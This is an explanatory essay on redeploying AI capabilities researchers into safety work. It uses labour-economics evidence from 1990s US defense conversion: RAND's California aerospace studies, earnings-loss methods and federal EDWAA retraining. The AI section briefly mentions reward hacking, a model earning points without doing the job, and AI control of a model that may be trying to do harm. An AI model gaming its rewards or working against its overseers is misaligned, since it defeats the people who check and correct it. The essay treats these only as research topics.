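# Moving AI capabilities researchers into safety work without ending their careers

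## Capabilities research, safety work and the defense cuts of the 1990s

AI capabilities research aims mainly to make AI systems able to do more, while safety work aims mainly to make them less likely to cause serious harm. The large AI companies employ people for both, often with the same training in machine learning. Some capabilities researchers come to think that the systems they help build are dangerous, and would rather work on safety than leave the field. Redeployment is a move of this kind, to work that has a different purpose but still uses most of the person's skills. If the person keeps the same employer, it is an in-house transfer.

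Governments tried redeployment on a large scale after the Cold War, when the United States and the former Soviet Union had far more weapons engineers and scientists than they still wanted. Moving military workers, firms and research to civilian use was called defense conversion. *A Just Transition?* (Powers and Markusen, 1999) reports that in the United States alone, a set of federal conversion programs had more than $16.5 billion between 1993 and 1997. Those programs left a long record of what happened to the people involved, while moves from AI capabilities research into safety work are still too few and recent to provide a comparable one.

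People in the field disagree about whether capabilities researchers should move at all. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI, and that a careful company can draw its rivals toward better practice. Amodei runs such a company, Anthropic, and concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field.

### What the two kinds of work consist of

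In 2026, Anthropic moved some staff from its pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference teams to safety projects (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

Pretraining is the first and longest stage in making a language model. The model processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each next one, and training adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to reduce its errors. A pretraining team chooses the data, designs the network and keeps a run going for weeks across thousands of chips. Reinforcement learning comes afterward. The model attempts tasks whose results a computer can score, such as competition mathematics or programs that must pass a test, and training strengthens whatever led to a good score. Reinforcement learning teams write the tasks and the scoring, and spend much of their time preventing the model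 from earning points without doing the job. Inference means running the finished model. Inference engineers reduce the time, memory and electricity that each answer takes, which lets the model work longer on a problem and take in more text at once. These savings also help with reinforcement learning, which consists largely of running the model repeatedly.

Safety work is more varied than capabilities research. Alignment researchers try to make a model pursue what its developers and users intend. Interpretability researchers look inside the network to find out how it produces its answers. Evaluators test for dangerous abilities and bad behavior before release, and monitoring teams watch for them afterward. Researchers in a related field, AI control, look for ways to constrain a model that may be trying to do harm. Safeguards teams build filters that block harmful requests, such as those for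 help with a biological weapon. Security teams protect the model's weights from theft.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field's philosophical origins to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about machines more intelligent than people as a threat to human survival. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper co-written by Amodei, turned this worry into an engineering agenda. Its five problems were harmful side effects, reward hacking (scoring well without doing what the designers meant), the supervision of systems whose work people cannot fully check, safe exploration, and reliability in conditions unlike the training data. A reinforcement learning engineer would recognize most of these problems from ordinary work.

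The two fields differ more in their standard of proof. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), capabilities researchers show that a system can do something, whereas safety researchers need evidence that nobody can make it do something. A model that behaves well in 99.9% of trials is a fine result for a capabilities team, which cares about average performance, but a safety team has to study the remaining 0.1% because it cares about the worst case. A researcher who moves into safety can therefore keep the same tools but must learn a different standard for when the work is finished.

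The line between capabilities research and safety work is disputed, partly because the same technique can serve both. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favors the ones they prefer, grew out of alignment research and did much to make chatbots good enough to sell. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capabilities, and found that about half of the benchmarks largely tracked capability. Correlations were high in areas including alignment, truthfulness and the supervision of stronger systems. They were low for bias and calibration (whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy), and negative for sycophancy and weaponization risk. A company can therefore report safety progress on the highly correlated benchmarks just by training a bigger model. The findings are better evidence about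 benchmarks than about researchers, who may do useful safety work that a poor benchmark doesn't measure.

*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some alignment techniques raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, because a model that reliably does what its user wants will also do so for a malicious user. The scope of safety work is also disputed. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) calls for a clear boundary between safety and security, and notes that the *International AI Safety Report* counts protection against malicious use as safety. A definition based on the work's main aim covers both fields, but it leaves some jobs hard to classify, and someone who joins an alignment team may still contribute to capabilities.

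### What a worker loses by moving

Economists call skills specific when they are worth more in one firm, field or task than elsewhere. A worker who earns 100 might earn 70 for general skill, which any employer would pay for, 20 for skill in a particular task, and 10 because the firm pays more than others would for the same person.

How much of the 20 survives a move depends on how alike the old and new tasks are. Gathmann and Schönberg (2008), in *How General is Human Capital?*, give the example of a carpenter, who can take more skill into cabinet making than into baking. In their simplest model every occupation mixes analytical and manual tasks, with a weight *a* between 0 and 1 on the analytical part. The share of task skill that carries over from occupation 1 to occupation 2 is then

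1 − |*a*₁ − *a*₂|

A worker who goes from an occupation with a weight of 0.75 to one with a weight of 0.5 keeps 75% of the task skill. A move from purely analytical to purely manual work keeps none. If "nearby" means the 75% case and "distant" means the 0% case, the worker who earned 100 faces these possibilities:

| Move | General skill | Task skill | Employer's generosity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
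| None | 70 | 20 | 10 | 100 |
| Same employer, nearby task | 70 | 15 | 10 | 95 |
| New employer, same task | 70 | 20 | 0 | 90 |
| New employer, nearby task | 70 | 15 | 0 | 85 |
| Same employer, distant task | 70 | 0 | 10 | 80 |
| New employer, distant task | 70 | 0 | 0 | 70 |

These totals are for the first day, before the worker has learned anything new. They are also calculated on the assumption that pay follows skill, but after an in-house transfer the company may keep paying 100 and absorb the difference itself.

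The preceding numbers are invented, but the measured pattern is similar. Gathmann and Schönberg used German social security records from 1975 to 2001, covering more than 100,000 workers, and surveys of the tasks people did in each occupation. They calculated that displaced workers, whose jobs were cut through no fault of their own, lose 12% of their wages if they find an occupation with similar skill requirements, and almost three times as much if they have to move to one with very different requirements. The sample included no AI researchers. The closest group is university graduates, for whom task skill accounted for at least 40% of the wage growth that came from accumulated skill, a higher share than for other workers.

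Losing a generous employer accounts for a modest part of what displaced workers lose, according to two American studies. *The Firm's Role in Displaced Workers' Earnings Losses*, using Ohio records, attributes about a quarter of the long-run loss to it. Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2020), in *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses*, put the share at 17% for people in Washington state who lost jobs in the Great Recession. Most of them found new employers at least as generous as the old ones, but their wages still dropped. More than half of the wage loss came from losing the fit between a particular worker and employer, which the 70/20/10 split leaves out. An in-house transfer might preserve some of that fit, though a new team and manager may spoil it.

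In this literature, an earnings loss is the gap between what a displaced worker earns and what the same person would have earned without losing the job. It can be much larger than the drop from the old pay to the new if pay in the old job would have kept rising, which matters a lot to anyone considering leaving a fast-growing industry.

### The size of the defense cuts

US military spending peaked in 1987 at 7.2% of GDP and had fallen to 4.6% by 1996. In *Defense-related employment and spending, 1996–2006*, Thomson (1998) calculated for the Bureau of Labor Statistics that private jobs dependent on defense fell 40% over those nine years, from about 3.5 million to 2.1 million. The count includes jobs at suppliers as well as weapons makers. Many of the jobs were recent, since the military build-up of the previous decade had added 1.9 million.

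Technical workers did not all fare alike. The figures for occupations below also include civilians who worked for the government.

| Defense-related jobs | 1987 | 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| All private industry | 3,544,000 | 2,123,000 |
| Aerospace industry | 492,300 | 228,000 |
| Electrical and electronics engineers | 95,900 | 51,600 |
| Aeronautical and astronautical engineers | 36,700 | 14,800 |
| Physicists and astronomers | 5,600 | 3,300 |
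| Computer engineers, scientists and systems analysts | 29,000 | 38,900 |

Defense jobs for aeronautical engineers fell by about 60% while those for computer specialists grew by a third, so the drawdown partly reflected a change in the skills the military wanted.

Powers and Markusen take the 1.4 million difference in private jobs as the number of workers who lost theirs, which is a little loose because Thomson's figures show the net change in jobs. They include a retirement that left a post empty but not a layoff from a post that someone else later filled. As a check, the separate counts of announced or recorded layoffs that Powers and Markusen cite came to 164,000 in 1993 and 235,000 in 1994, well above the official forecast of about 118,000 lost manufacturing jobs a year. Companies were also cutting jobs for reasons besides the budget. Combined sales at nine large contractors fell by 5.7%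 between 1989 and 1997, while the companies shed more than 11% of their employees.

The United States had been through a far bigger adjustment after 1945, when 12.4 million people left the defense industries within about three years, with little difficulty and without any special retraining program for war production workers. The Office of Technology Assessment (1992), in its *Summary and Findings* on lower defense spending, attributed this mainly to demand. Households had wartime savings to spend, and many factories only had to take their prewar machines out of storage to resume civilian production. General Motors was building its prewar models again within a couple of months.

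By 1990 there was no civilian business of that kind to go back to. Much of the defense industry had spent forty years with a guaranteed buyer and government money for research, behind what *Converting the Cold War Economy* (Markusen and Hill, 1992) calls a "wall of separation" from ordinary commerce. Its engineers knew how to meet a demanding specification at almost any cost, a skill that a maker of washing machines doesn't need. The jobs were also concentrated in a few places. Eight states had about half of them, and around Norwich and New London in Connecticut up to one worker in five held one, so people who lost their jobs there had to compete with former colleagues for new ones.

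### Laid off, or free to stay

The comparison with AI has an obvious weakness, because defense workers lost their jobs in a shrinking industry, whereas AI researchers would mostly be choosing to move out of a booming one.

In the earlier example, a laid-off engineer who finds nearby work at a new firm gets 85 instead of being unemployed. A capabilities researcher who makes the same move also gets 85, but could have stayed on 100, with a likely raise next year. A program for displaced workers does some good if it leaves them better off than unemployment would, but one for capabilities researchers has to compete with their current pay or offer something they value enough to make up the difference. Competition between AI developers makes this harder because it gives them a reason to assign people to capabilities rather than safety, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out.

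Leaving by choice also has advantages. Someone who decides to leave can prepare, wait for a suitable opening and turn down a bad one, and the people whose skills fit best will probably go first. The losses of displaced workers may therefore overstate how much skill a volunteer would lose, and they are little help in estimating how many people would volunteer. When a contractor closed a missile line, the jobs disappeared, but an AI company can replace someone who leaves the pretraining team, so the move adds a person to safety work without necessarily taking one away from capabilities.

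### Five questions for every case

The post-Cold War programs and the moves in AI differ in so many ways that a general verdict on "conversion" would not be very useful. Five narrower questions make the two easier to compare.

1. Who pays? The cost can fall on the worker through lower wages, on either employer, or on a government or donor. Powers and Markusen concluded that defense workers bore the brunt of it while their employers went on earning high profits.
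2. How much skill carries over? The answer depends on the old and new tasks more than on job titles. It includes habits of work, such as an engineer's attitude to cost or a researcher's idea of sufficient proof.
3. Are there jobs at the end? This is the demand side: the supply of suitable jobs and of buyers for the new work, as distinct from the training of workers. Markusen and Hill wanted new public programs in fields such as transportation and the environment for exactly this reason. AI safety is still a small field, at least by its share of AI publications, which *Misalignment or misuse?* puts at no more than about 2%. Publications are a poor guide to hiring inside companies, though.
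4. What happens to pay and standing? The two can come apart. A senior researcher may keep the same salary after a transfer and still become a beginner in the new subject, with fewer papers and less say.
5. Do people drift back? While military budgets were falling, a laid-off missile engineer had little to return to. A researcher who leaves a pretraining team can probably find another one that is hiring.

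## California's aerospace workers: what a lost defense job cost in pay

American aerospace employment peaked in 1987, when California had a quarter of the jobs. Over the next eight years the state lost a third of its aerospace jobs, and Los Angeles County lost half. Robert Schoeni, Michael Dardia, Kevin McCarthy and Georges Vernez tried to trace the workers for RAND, a nonprofit research institute, and published their findings in *Life After Cutbacks* (1996). *Defense Cutbacks* (Dardia, McCarthy and colleagues, 1996) summarizes that report along with companion studies of military base closures and small suppliers.

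### Where the workers went

RAND combined California's records of wages and unemployment payments to follow everyone who worked in the state's aerospace industry in 1989, 517,000 people, through the end of 1994. It compared them with 315,000 people who made other durable goods, such as machinery and cars. The study period included the worst of the cuts and ended before new federal assistance programs reached the workers.

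The programs were based on the assumption that defense workers suffered hardships other factory workers did not, which RAND set out to test. It found that the two groups fared similarly. They left the California workforce at about the same pace, those who lost jobs were out of work for about as long, and similar proportions found work again. Aerospace workers were slightly less likely to draw unemployment benefits, but those who did drew them for one to three weeks longer. In 1989, aerospace workers earned 10 to 15% more than other durable-goods workers of similar age and education, and they still did in 1994.

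Of the aerospace workers who had a California job at the end of 1994, two-thirds were still in aerospace and 9% were in other manufacturing. Wages for these two groups had grown by an average of 5% after inflation. Another 14% had moved to services, and their wages were 17% lower than before. For workers who moved to services from other durable-goods industries, wages fell 12%.

RAND also gives 5% as the average gain for the whole aerospace group, which is hard to reconcile with the losses in services. If 76% of the workers gained 5% and 14% lost 17%, the other 10% would have needed raises of more than a third for the average to reach 5%. Elsewhere the same summary describes wages as "slightly higher" than before the downturn, which seems more likely. A quarter of the workers with jobs at the end of 1994 earned at least 15% less than in 1989.

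These averages include the many aerospace workers who never lost their jobs. They are good evidence that the defense cuts did not ruin most aerospace workers, but much weaker evidence of what happened to those who were laid off. They also leave out anyone without a California paycheck at the end of 1994.

### The missing 39%

*Defense Conversion*, an opinion article from the same period in The Christian Science Monitor, attributes a much bleaker figure to RAND: 39% of the people who left aerospace between 1989 and 1994 did not reappear on the state's employment rolls. The figure has circulated widely, often as a measure of hardship, but RAND's own summary of the study doesn't include it.

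Even if the number is right, it is a share of the people who left aerospace and not of everyone who had worked there. RAND's other results make it possible to estimate how many people that would be. Let *E* be the share of the 1989 workforce with a California job at the end of 1994. Two-thirds of those people were still in aerospace, so the share who had left the industry is 1 − ⅔*E*, and the share missing from the records is 1 − *E*. If the missing were 39% of the leavers, then

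1 − *E* = 0.39 × (1 − ⅔*E*)

which gives *E* ≈ 0.82. On this reading, about 18% of the original workforce, or 91,000 people, had disappeared from the records. (The calculation treats "did not reappear" as meaning that someone was absent at the end of 1994.)

Many of the 91,000 would have dropped out of the state payroll files even without defense cuts. In a workforce with forty-year careers and an even spread of ages, one person in eight retires within five years, and Powers and Markusen describe defense workers as older than average. People also drop out of the files when they die, take a job in another state or start working for themselves, so the data can't distinguish an engineer who moved to Seattle for a raise from one who gave up looking for work in Burbank. Since other durable-goods workers left the California workforce at about the same rate, the 39% is weak evidence that defense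 workers suffered unusual harm.

But the gap in the records can also hide harm. Someone unemployed for two years had no wage to report and so did not lower RAND's average.

A UCLA study that looked only at laid-off aerospace workers found far more distress. About half of those who lost their jobs in 1989 were unemployed or out of the state two years later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chronic Joblessness Seen in State's Aerospace Industry*. The proportion was 59% in the Van Nuys-Burbank area and 60% in the core of Los Angeles. These figures also combine people who couldn't find work with people who found it outside the state. The third of workers who did find new jobs earned 33% less than before, according to the newspaper's other report on the study, *Aerospace Layoffs Lead to Chronic Joblessness*.

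### How economists measure an earnings loss

An earnings loss includes the raises a worker missed, so it can exceed the drop in pay. Suppose someone earning 100 loses a job and is earning 85 five years later. Pay has dropped 15%. If similar workers who kept their jobs now earn 110, the earnings loss is 25, or about 23% of what the worker could have expected to earn.

Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan developed the standard version of this comparison in 1993, using records from Pennsylvania. In simplified form, their method fits the following equation to the earnings of displaced workers and a comparison group:

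*y*ᵢₜ = αᵢ + γₜ + Σₖ δₖ*D*ᵏᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Here *y*ᵢₜ is what worker *i* earned in period *t*. αᵢ captures lasting differences between people, such as talent or education, and γₜ captures whatever affected everyone in that period, such as a recession. *D*ᵏᵢₜ equals 1 if the worker lost a job *k* periods earlier and 0 otherwise, so δₖ is the average earnings loss *k* periods after a layoff. Negative values of *k* cover losses that begin before the layoff, for example when a struggling firm cuts overtime. The last term, εᵢₜ, is the remaining variation. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan found long-term losses of about 25% among workers who had been with their employers for many years.

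People who have spent less time in a job tend to lose less pay when it ends. *The Long-Term Costs of Job Displacement for Young Adult Workers* (Kletzer and Fairlie, 2003) found large losses in the first three years, but five years after the job loss the shortfall in annual earnings had shrunk to about 9% for men and 12% for women.

The estimated loss depends heavily on the comparison group. Studies usually compare displaced workers with people who stayed employed throughout the study, but many workers who escape one round of layoffs lose or leave their jobs later. *Choosing a Control Group for Displaced Workers* (Krolikowski 2016) dropped the requirement of continuous employment, and the estimated long-run loss in a national survey fell from 25% to 5%. The 5% figure is closer to the loss from a job that might not have lasted anyway, like many in the shrinking defense industry, and the 25%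 figure is closer to the loss from a secure job.

RAND compared aerospace workers with workers in California's other durable-goods industries, where employment also fell, from 974,000 in 1989 to 803,000 in 1994. This is a sensible way to find out whether aerospace workers needed a special program, but it cannot measure how much pay they lost by being laid off, because the comparison group was in trouble too.

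Two members of the RAND team, Schoeni and Dardia, studied that question separately. Their *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers in the 1990s* (1997) estimated long-run losses of 17 to 25%, with large differences between workers. Unlike previous research, it did not find that earnings fell substantially before the layoff. An earlier version, *Wage Losses of Displaced Workers in the 1990s* (1996), followed 833,004 California workers between 1989 and 1994. That number is almost exactly the sum of RAND's two groups, so the loss estimate probably covers other factory workers as well as those in aerospace. The estimate is compatible with RAND's favorable averages because most of the people in those averages had kept their jobs or found similar ones.

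The policy dispute was about who should get help as well as how much workers had lost. *Special government assistance to defense-dependent industry workers* reports that some aerospace workers "suffered substantially" but fared much like others in durable goods, and questions the case for helping them separately. Powers and Markusen accept that the outcomes were similar, but conclude that all displaced manufacturing workers needed more help than they were getting.

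### Larger losses in local samples

Powers and Markusen report that defense workers who found new jobs typically took pay cuts of 20 to 40%. They also estimate that most of the workers displaced between 1987 and 1997 ended up in jobs that paid less and made poor use of their skills, and that "a sizable minority" lost at least half their earnings. No national sample of displaced defense workers existed, so they combined several local samples with interviews of officials, union leaders and companies.

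| Displaced workers | Sample size | Found work again | Drop in wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unisys, Flemington, New Jersey | 132 | 27% after one year | 46% on average |
| McDonnell Douglas, St. Louis | not given | 45% after one year | 44% on average |
| Defense workers in New England | about 5,000 | 49% after 18 months | 20–40% (most common range) |
| Union members at Lockheed Martin, Georgia, and Boeing, Seattle | 715 | 65% | 20% on average |

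The 20 to 40% range appears to come from New England, which had the largest sample but was also in a deep recession. The averages at Unisys and McDonnell Douglas were worse than this range, and the union members' average was at its lower end. About 23% of the union members had been recalled by their old employer, which may have helped. The samples cover different places, periods and kinds of worker, and even pooled they are not representative of the country.

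Timing explains part of the gap between these numbers and the 17 to 25% that Schoeni and Dardia found. Several of the local surveys asked about pay within a year or 18 months of the layoff, when losses are usually largest. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers Revisited* covers Connecticut, another state with many defense jobs, and puts the initial loss from mass layoffs at more than 30% and the loss after six years at no more than 15%. Those figures are for all industries, but if defense workers recovered at a similar rate, a 30% cut soon after the layoff would be consistent with a much smaller long-run loss.

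The same layoff can easily produce a typical pay loss of 20% and a loss of half for a minority of workers. *Adjusters and Casualties*, by Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues, found that a few catastrophic cases account for most of the average loss, while most workers recover quickly. Age, education and sex were weak predictors of who fell into which group, even among people laid off by the same firm. An average loss of 20% may therefore be a poor guide for someone weighing a risky move, because the more likely outcomes are a small loss and, less often, a very large one.

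### Engineers and production workers

AI researchers have more in common with aerospace engineers than with machinists, but the evidence on engineers' pay is thin. RAND's summary does not separate the two occupations. The UCLA study separated them only for unemployment, and found that engineers were among the worst affected. The Los Angeles Times reported that 41% of engineers faced long-term joblessness, which the study defined as 27 weeks of unemployment, compared with 42% of workers over 55.

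Thomas and Ong (2002), in *Barriers to Rehiring of Displaced Workers*, studied California's aerospace engineers. They too found long spells of unemployment, followed by lower earnings in the new job. The national collapse in defense jobs for aeronautical engineers left many people with the same narrow experience looking for work at once. Some of the extra time unemployed may also reflect choice, since an engineer with savings can wait for a suitable job.

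Production workers could also take large pay cuts. The Economic Roundtable, a Los Angeles research group, found cuts of up to 50% among those in the southeast of the county who took related jobs outside aerospace. The machinists' union members in the table above lost much less. It is unclear from the available figures which occupation lost the larger share of its pay, but they suggest that advanced technical training did little to protect workers from a long job search.

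### Lost skills or a lost employer

To separate the loss of a generous employer from other causes of a pay cut, economists treat a person's wage (in logarithms, so that differences are roughly percentages) as a sum of parts:

log wage = worker + employer + match

The worker part of pay stays with a person from job to job. The employer part is the premium a firm pays everyone, which economists estimate by following people who change firms. If people usually get a raise when they join a company and take a cut when they leave, the company pays a premium. The match part is whatever a particular worker earns at a particular firm beyond what the other two parts predict.

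Lachowska and colleagues used this kind of breakdown to find that the lost match mattered more than the employer's premium. The premium's share can't be added to the match's, because the first is a share of lost earnings, which also depend on hours, and the second is a share of lost wages. Most of the earnings loss came from lower hourly wages, which dropped at the layoff and recovered slowly. The estimates depend somewhat on method. In another version of the paper, they put the premium's share at 11% of the earnings loss, instead of 17%, and at 25% of the fall in hourly wages. The premium may also matter more in manufacturing. In the Ohio records discussed earlier, it explained about half of the loss for people laid off by manufacturing firms, twice its share for workers in general.

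RAND's figures for California's aerospace workers allow a rough estimate of how much of their pay loss came from leaving a well-paid industry. Aerospace workers who moved into services took an average pay cut of 17%, compared with 12% for durable-goods workers. If an ordinary durable-goods worker earned 100 in 1989 and a comparable aerospace worker earned 110 to 115, those cuts would leave them earning 88 and 91 to 95. The aerospace worker's lead would shrink from 10–15% to about 4–8%. Leaving a well-paid industry would therefore account for about 5 points of the 17% drop. The other 12 points match the loss for durable-goods workers generally, and probably reflect both unused skills and any premium that other manufacturers paid. This suggests that losing a high-paying employer explains the smaller part of the drop, but the comparison is crude, since people who went into services may have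 differed from those who stayed in manufacturing.

The match effect can include more than lost skill. An engineer's match with a missile maker might include years of experience with one guidance system, which is a skill, but it might also include a good manager or a role that happened to suit the person. Retraining could help replace the skill, but not the manager or the role.

How quickly workers adjusted after a layoff seems to matter too. In the Connecticut study, the losses were concentrated among people who had claimed unemployment benefits. Hanushek and colleagues found that workers with minimal losses had switched industries, occupations and especially regions soon after the layoff. Comparable workers with catastrophic losses eventually made about as many switches, but later. RAND's wage figures include only people still working in California, so they leave out any aerospace workers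 who recovered quickly by leaving the state.

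## Federal retraining of laid-off defense workers

Workers who changed jobs soon after a layoff tended to lose less pay. When the defense cuts began, the federal government already had a program meant to speed up such moves, Economic Dislocation and Worker Adjustment Assistance (EDWAA), which Congress had authorized in 1988 for displaced workers from any industry. The Department of Labor divided the money among the states, which passed most of it to local agencies to run the services. According to Powers and Markusen, the annual budget grew from $200 million to $1.35 billion in 1998.

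In 1991 Congress added $150 million for defense workers under the name Defense Conversion Adjustment. The money paid for counseling, retraining and help finding a job, much as EDWAA did. About $11 million of it went to 19 experimental projects, called the Defense Conversion Adjustment Demonstration. The department hired outside researchers to evaluate them.

### From layoff to placement

San Diego is a useful example, because its local agency ran both the regular program and one of the experiments, which included a course for engineers. The volume on laid-off workers in the U.S. Department of Labor's *Responses to Defense Cutbacks* (1997), the official evaluation, describes both. An aerospace engineer who lost a job there would have gone through roughly these steps:

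1. After a company announced a large layoff, agency staff visited the plant to explain what help was available. The engineer enrolled with the agency and claimed unemployment insurance from the state.
2. Counselors assessed the engineer's skills and interests, helped with a résumé and taught job-search methods. Someone whose skills were in demand locally might need nothing more.
3. An engineer who still couldn't find work could choose a course. In San Diego, staff also looked through the people already enrolled for candidates for two special courses. One taught CATIA, a program for designing parts in three dimensions, and the other taught quality management.
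4. The engineer took the course. EDWAA courses typically lasted 9 to 12 weeks, but the two special courses took only a month, with about 80 hours of instruction.
5. The agency helped the engineer look for a job, and later recorded whether the search had succeeded and what the new job paid.

The San Diego project trained 145 people in the two courses and placed at least 70% of them, but only after many months and much effort. The evaluators doubted that the graduates were any more employable than similar workers who had not taken the courses. San Diego had so many unemployed aerospace engineers that a month of extra training did little to distinguish one from another.

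### Why the program suited skilled workers badly

The Economic Dislocation and Worker Adjustment Assistance Act (EDWAA) worked best for people moving between similar jobs, who mainly needed to find out who was hiring. Engineers whose specialty few employers still wanted needed slower and more expensive help.

Income was the first obstacle. Basic unemployment insurance lasted 26 weeks, so someone who searched for 10 weeks and then took a 12-week course had only four weeks of benefits left to find a job. Training for a new profession could take much longer. In 1995 the average participant spent 34 weeks in EDWAA, eight weeks longer than basic benefits lasted. Some defense workers also had severance pay, but the evaluators found that a lack of financial support kept many from completing the experimental programs.

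The rules also limited how much agencies could spend on counseling. As a result, Powers and Markusen write, agencies paid little attention to workers' existing skills and where else they could use them. Many handed workers a list of growing occupations and asked them to choose one to train for. The list for Los Angeles began with retail salesperson, general office clerk, security guard and waiter, and systems analyst was second to last. Such lists ranked occupations by how many jobs they were expected to add, so large occupations tended to rank high even if they didn't use an engineer's training.

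Even a good counselor could do little about a shortage of suitable jobs. Retraining offices usually had no connection with the officials who tried to attract employers or help companies expand. One economic development official in New Jersey told researchers, "Anything to do with laid off workers we don't get involved with." Local governments could therefore promote industries that had no use for laid-off workers' skills, as happened with tourism in the shipbuilding area around Groton, Connecticut.

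Between 1992 and 1995, 68 to 72% of the people who completed EDWAA, the federal program for dislocated workers, found work. Powers and Markusen concluded that defense workers in the program did neither better nor worse than the rest. The lower rates in their local samples are hard to compare with EDWAA's because EDWAA's rate covers only people who had finished. Half of the Unisys workers in New Jersey, for example, were still in retraining a year after the layoff.

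A placement also counts the same whether an engineer finds another engineering job or becomes a security guard. A federal audit of 1991 participants, cited in the U.S. Department of Labor evaluation, found that 84% were employed within three years, but only 44% of those with jobs earned as much as they had before the layoff. Some of the 84% would have found work without the program, and the audit could not show how many.

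### How Washington divided the conversion money

Retraining for private-sector defense workers received about 1% of the federal conversion budget. The figures below come from Powers and Markusen and cover fiscal years 1993 to 1997.

| Purpose | Millions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Technology programs, including subsidies to firms | about 11,750 | 70% |
| Help for people employed directly by the military | 3,430 | 21% |
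| Help for communities, including an Energy Department program that also covered workers | 1,152 | 7% |
| Payments to defense contractors for restructuring costs | 179 | 1% |
| Retraining for displaced private-sector defense workers | 159 | 1% |

The government spent more reimbursing contractors for restructuring, largely after mergers, than retraining the workers they laid off. People leaving the armed forces or civilian jobs at the Pentagon could get extensive help finding work, priority for other federal jobs, and assistance with moving and selling a home. Under one program, an employer who hired a veteran could receive up to $10,000 toward wages during on-the-job training.

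The $159 million probably understates the help that private-sector workers received. It seems to leave out the $150 million from 1991, because the budget table starts in 1993. The total would then be $309 million, still less than a tenth of the spending on people from the military. At EDWAA's 1995 cost of $5,620 per participant who found work, $309 million would have paid for about 55,000 placements, in an industry that had lost about 1.4 million jobs.

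Defense workers could also use EDWAA's regular budget, but estimates of how much they received are poor. The White House expected about $178 million a year of general retraining money to reach them. Powers and Markusen's table puts it closer to $20 million. That figure is based on grants from a national reserve fund, so it would miss anyone who enrolled at the local office.

Powers and Markusen argue that the government owed these workers more because it was their industry's main customer and had effectively set the terms of their employment. The Congressional Budget Office took a different view in 1993, calling strong economic growth the "best solution to defense conversion." Growth helped people find jobs later in the decade, but it could not ensure that the jobs used their skills.

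### What the official evaluation found

Eight of the 19 experiments were for people who had lost defense jobs or were about to, and the rest helped companies avoid layoffs or communities plan for closures. The summary volume of *Responses to Defense Cutbacks* (Visher, McCanne and Kogan, 1997) found that none of the eight did better than the average EDWAA program at getting people through training, into jobs or into better-paid jobs.

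| Location | What the project offered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Titusville, Florida | Job-search help and short courses for workers from a canceled missile program | 109 of the 199 people who left the project found jobs, at 81% of their old pay on average |
| San Diego | Courses in design software or quality management | At least 70% of 145 trainees found jobs |
| San Diego | Help with starting technology businesses | 18 of 19 were still working on their plans five months after the course |
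| Binghamton, New York | Teams of engineers and managers developing products with local firms | 34 of 66 finished, and two ventures earned money |
| Burbank, California | Training in composite materials | About 50 trained, of whom probably fewer than half found work |
| Dallas–Fort Worth | Training to convert and repair vehicles that run on alternative fuels | 94 of 123 found jobs, 24 of them as technicians in that field |
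| Tempe, Arizona | Career counseling for women in defense jobs | More confidence, but little or no effect on employment |
| Clemson, South Carolina | Teacher training for people leaving the military | About 10 reached a classroom |
| Minneapolis | Courses for workers at risk of losing jobs at a munitions maker | Some avoided layoffs |

(San Diego appears twice because one project ran both programs.)

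In Titusville, the people who found jobs earned 81% of their former pay, which may have been roughly what their skills were worth to other employers. The evaluators thought that defense workers might earn as much as 25% more than other industries would pay them. Someone whose market value was 100 could therefore have been earning 125, and 81% of that is about 101. The organizers had expected most people there to find high-technology work quickly, but 45% of those who left the project had no job. The organizers had also limited training costs to an average of $500 per person, and many participants turned out to need longer courses.

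The Burbank project matched skills carefully and still failed. The machinists' union and the head of a small company compared the skills of aerospace workers with those needed to build electric vehicles. They expected particularly strong demand for mechanics who could make bodies, chassis and battery assemblies. But the electric vehicle companies were counting on new emissions rules to create a market. When the government delayed the rules, the companies struggled and the jobs did not appear. The project then trained people in composite materials for a panel of other employers, but those employers were soon cutting staff too.

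The Texas project had a similar problem. Its planners expected anti-pollution laws to create demand for mechanics who could work on vehicles powered by propane or natural gas, and they advertised jobs paying $12 to $17 an hour. The laws did not create that demand, and the graduates who found such work earned $8 to $10 an hour because employers considered them beginners. The training was good, and two local colleges planned to keep offering it.

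Several projects also had trouble finding participants. Companies postponed or canceled layoffs, some workers refused to believe their jobs were gone for good, and planners overestimated how many people wanted help. The more successful projects tended to have staff with long experience helping displaced workers. Universities and unions new to the task sometimes neglected basic services or duplicated courses the local agency already ran.

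Visher and colleagues thought the projects for companies were more promising. At AM General, which makes the Humvee in South Bend, Indiana, a $500,000 grant paid for training in teamwork and problem-solving at the company and its suppliers. The company avoided a planned layoff of 400 people by moving workers from its traditional defense division to divisions with new commercial and military customers. This worked partly because commercial sales rose 22% in three years. The evaluators considered the case their strongest evidence of an avoided layoff. Most companies in these projects said they would have tried to change without federal help, though more slowly.

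All these results come from case studies. The researchers visited each project two or three times, interviewed staff and some participants, and collected the projects' own figures. They had no comparison group, so they could not tell how many participants would have found jobs without the projects, or how much worse a project might have done in a weaker local economy.

The U.S. Department of Labor volume suggests that the experiments did no better than the existing system because that system was more effective than people thought. This is hard to reconcile with Powers and Markusen's account of engineers choosing courses from lists of clerical and retail jobs, but the two sources use different standards. EDWAA could be reasonably good at getting people into work while making poor use of their knowledge.

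### Translating shipyard skills in Groton

The production workforce at Electric Boat, a Navy submarine shipyard in Groton, fell from more than 8,000 in 1989 to fewer than 2,000 in the late 1990s. During the first four rounds of layoffs, the company did little to help people find new jobs. The nearby Foxwoods casino hired more of the former workers than any other employer. Most of the jobs they found paid less than the shipyard and made little use of their shipyard skills.

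The area had already received federal money. Powers and Markusen quote an account in which a series of studies and several million dollars in grants produced minor infrastructure improvements and a new development authority. A consultant had recommended pursuing health care and tourism. Manufacturing jobs in the surrounding county fell from 32,000 to 22,000 between 1989 and 1996.

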